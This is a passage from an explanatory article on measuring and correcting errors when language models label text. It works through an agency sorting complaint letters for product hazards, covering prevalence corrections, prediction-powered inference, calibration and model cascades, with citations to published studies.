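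The wording of a grader's instructions can also change its marks. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers that ordinary code had already scored. Given only the question, the correct answer and the response being marked, it marked all 480 correctly. When the instructions also named the constraint behind each pair, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the constraint had been removed. If the agency uses a model to mark its tests, it shouldn't tell the grader that a pair is about electric shocks. Code can do the marking instead, since the only permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".

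### Consistent answers that are wrong

A model that misreads a rule will usually misread it every time. Zhang and colleagues took one statement from each of 93 further agreements and asked four models about each statement twelve times, using four forms of the request and running each form three times. Jev gave the same label all twelve times for 84 statements, but 17 of those labels (20%) were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent, giving the same label every time for 76 statements, but only 6 of those labels (8%) were wrong.

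This also limits what the agency can gain by asking three times and taking the majority answer. On the same 93 statements, voting changed the four models' accuracy by −1.0 to +0.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and three calls cost about three times as much as one. About 74% of Jev's wrong answers came from the 17 statements that it got wrong every time, and voting can't correct those. For 13 of the 17, the agreement didn't mention the matter, but Jev kept answering that it supported or contradicted the statement. The agency can find such consistent errors only by comparing the answers with reference labels.

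### Tests for the complaint letters

The agency can combine all three kinds of test. It should write new examples for this instead of reusing those in the codebook:

| Original letter | Edited letter | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The iron gave me a shock | The price of the iron gave me a shock | Yes, then no |
| The charger melts after an hour | The charger stops after an hour | Yes, then no |
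| I burned my hand on the oven shelf | I burned my hand on the oven's control knob | No, then yes |
| Something is wrong with my lamp | Something is wrong with my lamp, and it sparks | Cannot tell, then yes |
| The iron gave me a shock | The iron gave me a shock, but the shop has repaired it | Yes both times |
| The fan blade flew off and hit the wall | The same letter with a demand for a refund at the top | Yes both times |

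Which changes are relevant depends on the codebook. A repair makes no difference here, but it would if the agency counted only present dangers. Two staff members should label both versions of each pair without seeing the model's answers, and drop or rewrite any pair they disagree on.

Staff should fix the pass criteria before they see any results. Reasonable ones might be:

- **Repeats:** of 300 real letters that staff send twice, no more than 3 get a different answer the second time.
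- **Irrelevant changes:** staff make one kind of edit at a time to the same 300 letters, such as reversing the options, renaming them or changing the customer's name. No edit changes more than 3 answers beyond the number that changed in the repeat test.
- **Relevant changes:** of 100 pairs with different right answers, the model gets both halves right in at least 95. It never answers "no" to a version that describes a fire or an electric shock.

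The model has to answer both halves of a pair correctly, because otherwise one that always answers "yes" would earn half the marks on pairs where the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but a small test can't show that a model meets a very strict limit. For example, a model that fails 3% of such pairs would still pass every pair in a 100-pair test about one time in 20.

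Staff should look at every failure as well as the total. If the model fails mostly on burns, the codebook may not explain clearly enough which parts are hot by design. If renaming the options changes many answers, the model is probably relying too little on the definitions. Staff should rerun the whole set whenever the prompt or options change or the provider changes the model.

Staff wrote the pairs to be difficult and chose how many of each kind to include, so a model that passes 95 of 100 pairs doesn't necessarily find 95% of the hazards in the post. To estimate how many hazards the model misses in a month, staff need a random sample of the letters customers actually sent.

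## How can a sample of human labels measure and correct the errors?

In September, the model flags 900 of the agency's 10,000 letters. Some flagged letters report no hazard and some unflagged ones do. These two kinds of error rarely cancel out, so a manager who reports that 900 customers wrote in about hazards will probably be wrong.

Suppose for now that the agency knows the error rates exactly. The model flags 90% of the letters that report a hazard (a sensitivity of 0.90) and 5% of those that don't (a specificity of 0.95). If no letter had reported a hazard that month, the model would still have flagged 5% of them, or 500. It flagged 400 more than that. Each letter that reports a hazard adds 0.85 to the expected number of flags, because the model flags it with probability 0.90 rather than 0.05. So the 400 extra flags imply that about 471 letters (400 / 0.85) reported a hazard.

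To write this as a formula, let $p$ be the share of letters that the model flags, $\theta$ the prevalence (the share that really report a hazard), $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The flags consist of true cases that the model caught and non-cases that it got wrong:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1} = \frac{0.09 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = 4.7\%$$

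Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, which make the same two kinds of error. Here is what it implies for the agency:

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 424 | 476 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 47 | 9,053 | 9,100 |
| Total | 471 | 9,529 | 10,000 |

Of the 900 letters flagged for the inspectors, 424 report a hazard. The precision, which is the share of flags that are right, is therefore 47%, even though the model is right about 94.8% of all letters.

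Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If half of the letters reported hazards, as in a balanced test set, 95% of the same model's flags would be right, but only 15% would be right if 1% of the letters did. The agency therefore can't expect precision measured on a balanced test set to hold for the ordinary post.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to models that grade other models' answers. Researchers commonly report the unadjusted share of answers that the grader marks as correct. That share is too high when few answers are really correct and too low when most are. With the agency's error rates, the raw share goes from too high to too low when the true share passes one third, so the agency's raw 9% was bound to be too high.

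Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of answers as the voters. The correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models they studied.

### What 400 letters can show

The agency doesn't know its error rates. To estimate them, staff have to label a random sample of letters and compare their labels with the model's answers.

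A random sample of 400 letters contains only about 19 that report hazards. If the model flagged 17 of these, its estimated sensitivity is 89%. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in about 95% of such samples, runs from roughly 69% to 97%. The model could be missing anywhere from one hazard in 30 to nearly one in three. The specificity estimate is less uncertain because it is based on the other 381 letters. If the model left 362 of them unflagged, the interval is 92% to 97%.

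Yet uncertainty about specificity affects the corrected total more, because specificity applies to so many letters. If the true specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected total would be 357 hazards instead of 471. At 0.96, it would be 581. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 would raise the total only to 533.

Lee and colleagues give an interval for the corrected total that takes all of this into account. It is based on the following variance, where $n$ is the number of letters that the model judged, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of hazards and non-hazards in the labelled sample:

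$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

With small adjustments for the sample size, the interval for the agency is 2.0% to 7.7%, or about 200 to 770 letters, which is very wide. The staff would have got a more certain estimate by ignoring the model's ten thousand judgements and using only their own labels. They found 19 hazards in 400 letters, which is 4.75%, and the usual interval for that figure is about 270 to 680 letters.

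This happens because hazards are rare. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected model beats the same number of human labels used alone, assuming the model can judge as many items as needed. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the corrected model does better only when prevalence is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 0.90, the range is 17% to 83%. None of the seven models they tested as judges on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

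A random sample of 400 letters gives the agency a usable total but a poor estimate of the share of hazards the model misses. To estimate sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points, staff would need to see about 140 hazards, which at a prevalence of 4.7% would require labelling about 2,900 letters. Adding known hazards from old inspection files would be quicker, but those may be the obvious cases, and the sample would then overstate the model's sensitivity.

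### Combining the labels with the model's answers

There are better ways of using the same 400 labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's average over all items and subtract its average error in the labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta^{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr)$$

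Here $f$ is the model's answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $Y$ is the human label. The first sum covers the $N$ letters that only the model has judged, and the second covers the $n$ letters that people have also labelled.

In the agency's sample of 400 letters, the model flagged 19 harmless letters and missed 2 hazards. It therefore flagged 17 more letters than there were hazards, an excess of 4.25 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 9% that it flagged overall gives a corrected estimate of 4.75%.

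The agency has gained nothing from this method, because the human labels alone gave the same figure and a slightly narrower interval. The width of the method's interval depends mostly on how much the difference between the model's and the human's labels varies from letter to letter, and here the model was wrong about 21 letters while only 19 report hazards. The method improves on the human labels alone when the model's errors are rarer than the thing the agency is counting.

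*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the model's answers a weight, $\lambda$, that software chooses to make the interval as narrow as possible. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of hazards in the human sample, and the bracket compares how often the model flags letters in general with how often it flags them in the sample. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the previous method.

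Suppose the model had flagged 40 letters in the sample, or 10%, instead of 36. The sample would then probably contain slightly more hazards than usual, so the estimate should come down a little. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts the full percentage point. The tuned version multiplies that adjustment by a weight, which for the agency is best set at about 0.45, so it subtracts less than half a point. It also narrows the interval to the width that about 640 human labels would give without the model. According to the theory and experiments in *PPI++*, this tuning is essentially never worse than human labels alone or the plain method.

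Both versions require the labelled letters to be a random sample of the letters the agency wants to describe. The model's answers must also be independent of those labels, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses, so staff can't use the 400 letters to improve the prompt and then use them again to correct the total. If the agency meets these conditions, a bad model won't help much, but it won't bias the result.

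The first condition rules out reusing an old correction after prevalence has changed. Suppose hazards rise to 8% of letters in January, when people turn their heaters on, and the model flags 11.8%. Subtracting September's gap of 4.25 points would give 7.55%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with the error rates from the start of the example, still gives 8%. Lee and colleagues showed that it stays unbiased when prevalence changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That is a big assumption for a new season's letters, so a fresh sample is safer whichever method the agency uses.

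### Choosing which letters people read

So far, every letter has had the same chance of being sampled, and staff have spent most of their time on letters about late refunds. In stratified sampling, staff divide the letters into groups, or strata, and draw a random sample from each. An obvious way to divide the letters is by the model's answer.

Suppose staff label 225 of the 900 flagged letters and 175 of the 9,100 unflagged ones, again 400 in total. Each flagged letter in the sample represents 4 letters, and each unflagged one represents 52. If staff find 106 hazards among the flagged letters and one among the unflagged, the estimated total is 106 × 4 + 1 × 52 = 476, a prevalence of about 4.8%. Without the weights, the estimated prevalence would be 107/400, or about 27%.

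Here are the results of each method with 400 labels (the intervals are rounded):

| Method | Estimated hazards | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen | 475 | 200 to 770 |
| Random sample, human labels alone | 475 | 270 to 680 |
| Random sample, plain prediction-powered inference | 475 | 250 to 700 |
| Random sample, *PPI++* | 475 | 310 to 640 |
| Stratified sample, weighted human labels | 476 | 360 to 590 |

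The stratified sample does best, and it also estimates precision to within about 6 points. But its interval for sensitivity is only rough, because the estimate of missed hazards in the whole ordinary queue depends on a single letter. One hazard in 175 letters is compatible with 9 to nearly 290 missed hazards among the 9,100, and so with a sensitivity from 60% to 98%. If the agency cares most about missed hazards, it should label more of the unflagged letters. It could divide these again, for example by the probability the model gave to "yes", and label more of the doubtful ones. Every letter still needs some chance of selection, as it did for the expert's reviews.

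### Correcting a regression

Besides a total, the agency may want to know whether hazards are more common in products less than two years old. It could answer this with a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with other facts about each letter. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) shows that uncorrected labels can make the regression misleading. In its simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. The problem comes from labelling errors that are related to the question being asked. For example, if customers describe faults in new products more fully, and the model labels full descriptions more accurately, new products will look more dangerous than they are.

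Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with a pseudo-outcome:

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

The formula has the same form as the earlier correction for doubtful staff labels. Here $\hat g_i$ is the predicted human label for letter $i$, $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the letter and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the letter's chance of being in the sample. Software splits the letters into several parts and predicts the labels in each part using only the human labels in the others, so that no letter's own label affects its prediction.

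Suppose the software predicts 0.47 for every flagged letter and 0.005 for every unflagged one. With the stratified sample, the pseudo-outcomes are:

| Letter | Prediction | Chance of being in the sample | Human label | Pseudo-outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, not in the sample | 0.47 | 1/4 | none | 0.47 |
| Flagged, in the sample | 0.47 | 1/4 | 1 | 2.59 |
| Flagged, in the sample | 0.47 | 1/4 | 0 | −1.41 |
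| Unflagged, not in the sample | 0.005 | 1/52 | none | 0.005 |
| Unflagged, in the sample | 0.005 | 1/52 | 1 | 51.745 |
| Unflagged, in the sample | 0.005 | 1/52 | 0 | −0.255 |

The 10,000 values again add up to 476. The method has no advantage here for a plain total, because the predictions use only the flag that already defines the strata. But the agency can also regress the last column on product age, and the errors will average out there too. No single value is meaningful on its own, since a letter can't report 51.745 or minus 1.41 hazards.

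Egami and colleagues prove that this works in large samples even if the model's labels are badly biased. More accurate model labels only make the result more precise. The researcher must know each letter's probability of being sampled, and none may be zero. All the letters must also be available when she draws the sample, so the method doesn't cover letters that arrive later.

A proof for large samples doesn't show what happens with a few hundred labels. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference on four collections of text. Four models, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labelled the texts. For each collection, the researchers ran a regression using human labels for every text, then measured how close each method came to those results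 with only some of the human labels.

On average, both methods came closer than the same human labels used alone. Design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two, but on a collection about misinformation it did worse than the human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why. Both methods became unstable below 200 human labels, so an agency that can afford only 100 can probably not expect much from either.

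Keeping the model's probabilities helps a little more. A table of labels records a plain "yes" both for a letter with a 95% probability of "yes" and for one with 55%, so the agency loses any information in the difference. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category in three collections (news sentences, online comments and reports of protests). They ran the same regressions twice, once with the probabilities and once with only the most likely category.

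Using the probabilities reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and collection, by 3.4% to 20.8% with a correction like plain prediction-powered inference and by 0.6% to 4.1% with design-based supervised learning. At small budgets, design-based supervised learning with the probabilities needed about 6% to 12% fewer human labels for the same accuracy on the news sentences and protest reports, but sometimes needed just as many on the comments.

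Without any human correction, the probabilities did better in only five of the nine combinations. They therefore don't replace human labels, but saving the probabilities takes almost no effort.

Wang and Li's results also agree with the agency's example. Plain correction with hard labels was less accurate than human labels alone on the comments and the protest reports, for all three models. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine combinations.

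### How often uncorrected labels change the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how using a model to label texts affects research findings. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from published social science, with at least five prompts for each task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative Party manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels for the same texts.

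They call it LLM hacking when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. Their overall risk score gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a statistically significant difference and those where they didn't. By this score, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. With GPT-4o's labels, researchers would have:

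- found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, although a sound test should do so about 5% of the time;
- missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed;
- reported a difference in the wrong direction in another 4%.

Accurate labels from the model did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement among the human labellers didn't predict a low risk of wrong conclusions either. Passing the alternative annotator test described earlier also didn't guarantee sound conclusions, because that test compares answers about individual texts.

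A researcher who wanted a particular result could have chosen among the study's models and prompts to produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and to reverse a real difference in 68% of cases. A manager at the agency could do the same by trying six prompts and keeping the one that shows hazards falling. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the model, prompt and hypothesis in advance and reporting every combination tried.

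They also tested 21 remedies, which combined ways of choosing texts for people to label, using those labels and choosing the model. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a statistical correction, left false differences at 30% to 38%. Using just 100 human labels, without a model, reduced them to around 10%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced them, as did confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong. But these two corrections missed many more real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than mixing human and model labels without a correction. On average, 1,000 human labels used alone gave the lowest overall risk, which was still about 20%.

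This seems to contradict the two studies in which corrected methods beat human labels alone. I would not read it as a verdict against correction, because the studies measure different things. -

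## Which cases should go to a stronger model or a person?

A corrected total gives the agency the number of customers who reported hazards in September, but it doesn't identify the 47 or so letters that the model missed among the 9,100 it left unflagged. Reading all 9,100 would find most of them but make the model pointless. The agency can instead escalate some letters to a stronger model or a person. The obvious way to choose them is by the probability that the model assigns to "yes".

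### Working out a cut-off

Suppose that reading a letter costs the agency 1 unit and missing a hazard costs 50. If a letter has probability $p$ of reporting a hazard, leaving it unread costs $50p$ on average. Reading it is worthwhile when

$$50p > 1, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{1}{50} = 0.02$$

In general, the cut-off is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. Reading 100 letters at 3% costs 100 and prevents about three misses, which would have cost 150. Staff may still find a cut-off of 0.02 low, because the model's answer to such letters is plainly "no", and they should expect about 97 of the 100 to be harmless.

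The figure of 50 is a policy decision that no model can make for the agency. If managers think a missed hazard is as bad as 200 unnecessary readings, the cut-off falls to 0.005. The calculation also works only if two in a hundred of the letters given a 2% probability describe a hazard, and if the person who reads a letter recognises the hazard in it.

### Checking the probabilities

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, staff group letters by the probability the model gave them, label a random sample from each group, and compare. The result is a reliability table. Here is an invented one for 10,000 letters, with the sample results scaled up to each whole group:

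| Stated probability | Letters | Hazards implied | Hazards found | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 30 | 0.5% |
| 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 30 | 1% |
| 30% | 500 | 150 | 75 | 15% |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 150 | 50% |
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 190 | 95% |
| Total | 10,000 | 730 | 475 | 4.75% |

This model ranks the letters well, since hazards are more common in each higher group. But it overestimates the risk in every group except the last.

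Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It is the average gap between the stated and observed shares, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{stated}_b - \text{observed}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here the ECE is 0.0255, or about two and a half percentage points. That is more than half the 4.75% share of letters that really report hazards. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. A program that gave every letter a probability of 4.75% would have an ECE of zero, but it wouldn't separate the letters that report hazards from those that don't.

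The Brier score would expose that program. It is the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the truth $y_i$, which is 1 for a hazard and 0 for none:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The program that always gives 4.75% scores 0.045, and the model in the table scores 0.023. If the agency replaced each stated probability with the observed share for its group, the score would fall only to 0.021, because most of the remaining error comes from letters that the model can't tell apart.

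The error matters most near the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.02, an agency using the stated probabilities would read every letter in the bottom four groups of the table, 4,000 in all. Reading the 3,000 letters at a stated 4% would cost 3,000 but prevent only 30 misses, worth 1,500. The agency would pay 5,500 in total for readings and misses. If it used the observed shares instead, it would read 1,000 letters, miss 60 hazards and pay 4,000.

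A model that understates the risk does more harm. If the model gave each of the 6,000 letters a 1% chance of reporting a hazard, but 3% of them did, the agency would skip them all and miss 180 hazards. Missing those hazards would cost 9,000, while reading the letters would have cost 6,000.

### Recalibration on crash reports

Rafe and Das (*Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, 2026) found this kind of overstatement in a real task. Police officers in Texas write a short account of each crash, often mentioning details the form has no box for. They used Jev, the typed decision model, to code 195,857 of these accounts for factors such as fatigue, alcohol and vehicle defects. People then judged a sample without seeing Jev's answers, which gave 2,416 usable judgements on 16 factors.

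Jev's probabilities averaged 4.8%, but the factors were present in only 2.7% of cases after Rafe and Das weighted the sample to match the full set of cases. Adding up the probabilities to count crashes with these factors would have given a total about 80% too high.

They corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, to labelled examples:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

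Here $p$ is the stated probability and $p'$ is the corrected one. For the agency's table, $a = -0.8$ and $b = 1.2$ would turn 4% into about 1%, 30% into 14% and 70% into 55%. The letters stay in the same order, but those with a stated probability of 4% now fall below the cut-off.

Rafe and Das fitted the curve on half of the crash accounts, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. On the held-out half, the calibration error fell by a factor of 3.3, from 0.0231 to 0.0069. The labelling took about 3.4 hours per person, which is not long for data on this scale.

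Fitting a separate curve to each factor improved calibration for 10 of the 11 factors with enough positive cases, but made it slightly worse for vehicle defects. Another five factors had fewer than 20 positive cases, too few to fit a separate curve.

Recalibration can't separate cases that have the same score. Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places and never goes below 0.01, so an agency with a cut-off of 0.005 would have to read every letter unless it first recalibrated the scores. Even then, it would have to read all or none of the letters scored 0.01. In the crash reports, Jev judged that about 0.1% of accounts probably mentioned pregnancy, but its average probability was about 1%, and accounts scored 0.01 contributed 80% of that average.

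A better model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Rafe and Das also prompted two large language models for probabilities on the same accounts. Claude Fable 5.1 matched the human labels more closely than Jev did, but its calibration error was slightly higher, at 0.0282. GPT-5.6 Sol had an error of 0.0027 but missed more of the true cases than the other two.

A correction fitted on another task can't replace labelling the agency's own letters. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler correction, with one adjustable number, on three sets of questions. The best setting made Jev's probabilities more extreme on one set and less extreme on the other two. On new questions from the same sets, the fitted settings improved the probabilities for one set and worsened them for two.

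How much review a model seems to need also depends on the measure of success. Rafe and Das calculated what share of the flagged records a person would have to read for 90% of the accepted flags to be right. The share was 0.8% over all factors together, 72% for wrong-way driving, and zero for vehicle defects, because 96% of Jev's vehicle-defect flags were right. But Jev found only 54% of the vehicle defects that people found. A rule that sends only doubtful flags to a person would miss the other 46%, and those letters matter most to the agency.

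### How a cascade works

People are expensive, so the agency may want a stronger model to deal with the doubtful letters first. A cascade is an arrangement in which a cheap model judges everything and a more expensive one judges only what the cheap one can't settle. *Semantic Operators*, whose system lets a database filter rows by a phrase, builds one like this:

1. The cheap model gives every row a score for how likely it is to meet the condition.
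2. The software draws a sample of at least 100 rows, favouring those that tell it more, and has the expensive model judge them.
3. From the sample it calculates two cut-offs. The upper one keeps the share of wrong acceptances low, and the lower one keeps the share of missed rows low.
4. It accepts rows at or above the upper cut-off and rejects those below the lower one, without asking the expensive model.
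5. The expensive model judges everything in between.

Based on the agency's reliability table, cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.9 would give 200 letters an automatic "yes" and 9,000 an automatic "no". The expensive model would judge the other 800 and the sample.

The user sets a precision target, a recall (also called sensitivity) target and a failure probability $\delta$. The system is designed to meet both targets with probability $1-\delta$. In the paper's experiments, the default targets are 90% and $\delta$ is 0.2, so up to one run in five may miss a target.

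The targets are relative to a "gold" algorithm, which for a filter means running the expensive model on every row. The guarantee doesn't cover whether that model's answers are true. Suppose the model flags 900 of the agency's letters and catches 424 of the 471 real hazards. A cascade with 90% recall only has to find 810 of those 900 flags. If the 90 it misses contain the same share of real hazards as the full 900, the cascade catches about 382 hazards, or 81%. If all 90 are real hazards, it catches 334, or 71%. It might also catch a few hazards that the expensive model missed, but this isn't guaranteed.

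### Guarantees and their conditions

The calculation in *Semantic Operators* uses a normal approximation, which is accurate for large samples but may not be for 100 rows. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) show that SUPG, an earlier method that relies on such an approximation, sometimes missed its target in more than 75% of runs when the user had allowed a failure rate of 10%.

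Their own method, BARGAIN, meets a user's target for accuracy, precision or recall with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the sample size. For accuracy, it starts with a high cut-off and has the expensive model judge a sample of the rows above it until there is enough evidence that the cheap model meets the target there. It then repeats this with lower cut-offs, stopping when the cheap model seems to miss the target. This puts the expensive calls where they are most informative. On eight real datasets, BARGAIN avoided up to 86% more of these calls than SUPG.

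The guarantee doesn't require the cheap model's scores to be calibrated. If the scores are poor, BARGAIN still meets its target but saves little. But BARGAIN treats the expensive model's answers as correct, as *Semantic Operators* does, and its guarantee covers only the dataset it sampled, so the agency would need a new sample for October's letters.

Because hazards are rare, a program that always answers "no" could meet an accuracy target of 90%. The agency should set a recall target instead, but Zeighami and colleagues prove that when true cases are few, no method can guarantee high recall without also letting through many false alarms. They offer a weaker guarantee for such data, designed for realistic conditions rather than the worst case.

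Conformal prediction, a family of methods that set a cut-off by ranking a new case among old ones, can use people's labels instead of the expensive model's answers. Suppose the agency has a random sample of hazard letters, 99 in all, that people have labelled as hazards. It sorts them by the model's probability of "yes" and takes the fifth-lowest probability as its cut-off. Any new letter below the cut-off goes to the ordinary queue, and the rest go to a person.

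A new letter that reports a hazard is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling below the cut-off is at most 5 in 100. For $n$ labelled hazards and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lfloor \alpha\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 19 hazards and a miss rate of 5%, $k$ is 1, so the cut-off is the lowest score among them. With 18, $k$ is 0 and no letter may skip review. A random sample of 400 letters, which contains about 19 hazards, is therefore only just enough. A single oddly worded letter in it could also push the cut-off so low that staff have to read nearly everything.

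This method works with any model, however badly calibrated. The main condition is that new hazards resemble the labelled ones, so it can fail when a new product has an unfamiliar fault. The 5% is also an average over all the samples the agency might have drawn. With only 19 hazards, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the agency's cut-off will miss more than 10%. The target also applies to hazards overall, not to each type, so the method could meet it while missing 2% of letters about electric shocks and half of those about poisonous paint.

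People's labels can also set the threshold in a cascade of models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 method, chooses its threshold on a separate set of labelled cases to guarantee agreement with people. This guarantee is more useful to the agency than one of agreement with a larger model, although its usefulness depends on how well those people applied the codebook.

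### When a stronger model helps

In Li and colleagues' study, Jev and GPT-6 Astra judged which of two answers to a question was better, or whether an answer fitted the evidence supplied. GPT-6 cost 277 times as much per judgement. The researchers accepted Jev's verdict when its highest probability passed a threshold and otherwise used GPT-6's.

In the current version of this study, the cascade sent 31% of 1,610 new pairs of answers to GPT-6, using a threshold fixed in advance. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. Tang and Zheng's review gives what is apparently an early result from the same study, in which the cascade scored 92.5 against 93.1 for GPT-6 alone, at 57% of the fee.

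The reason becomes clear when the judgements are split by Jev's confidence:

| Jev's highest probability | Judgements | Jev right | GPT-6 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

Paying for GPT-6 would have gained nothing in the first group. It helped in the second group, mostly with questions where the judge had to work something out, such as a mathematics problem or whether code runs correctly.

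The saving depends on how much of the work is hard. On two new sets of questions, Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. Li and colleagues chose the escalation thresholds using 100 labelled examples from each set. They recommend setting the threshold by the lower end of a confidence interval for accuracy instead of the estimate itself. With about 100 labels, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

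A cascade fails when the first model is confidently wrong. When the worse answer was the more elaborately written one, 7.9% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one. The agency might see the same problem with a long, polished letter about a refund that mentions a burning smell once.

Sometimes no available model is good enough. Li and colleagues asked Jev and GPT-5.4 whether general answers contained false statements, without giving them evidence to check the answers against. Jev agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 56%, but both were highly confident, with average top probabilities of 0.91 and 0.96. Passing a case from one such model to another would cost money without settling it.

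### Errors that models share

A second model can correct a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 5,003 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. They took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers among the graded judgements in each of seven collections, 84 in all, and compared them with the verdicts of three cheaper language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%, judging by how often they gave the same wrong answer to similar texts.

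More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of the errors. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, made errors that were more distinctive, but the three cheaper models still repeated 86.5% of its most confident ones.

Some of these may not be real errors. Several people had rated the text in 72 of Jev's 84 apparent errors, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those 72. But the models also repeated Jev's answer in cases where the raters had all agreed.

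As a result, cascades saved money but added little accuracy. When Jev judged first and the thresholds were tested on separate data, the best cascade of Jev and a cheaper language model beat the best single judge by 1.5 points, but the cascade did worse than that judge on six of the nine collections. On seven of the nine, a cascade could match the best language model at less than half its cost.

Li and colleagues' study agrees with this one about the most confident verdicts, although their results seem to conflict. In Li and colleagues' data, Jev gave 2,332 verdicts a probability of 1, and on all but two of these, GPT-6 and Jev were either both right or both wrong. Their cascade gained from the doubtful cases, where GPT-6 could often reason its way to an answer that Jev had missed. More reasoning is less likely to help with a criterion that all models interpret the same way and people interpret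 differently.

Shared errors are not unique to Jev. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Counting only these cases keeps models from looking similar merely because both are accurate. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The study covered more than 350 models, according to Rao and Callison-Burch. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. This is a problem for a cascade, because the models most worth escalating to tend to share the most errors.

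Asking many models and counting votes doesn't get round this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

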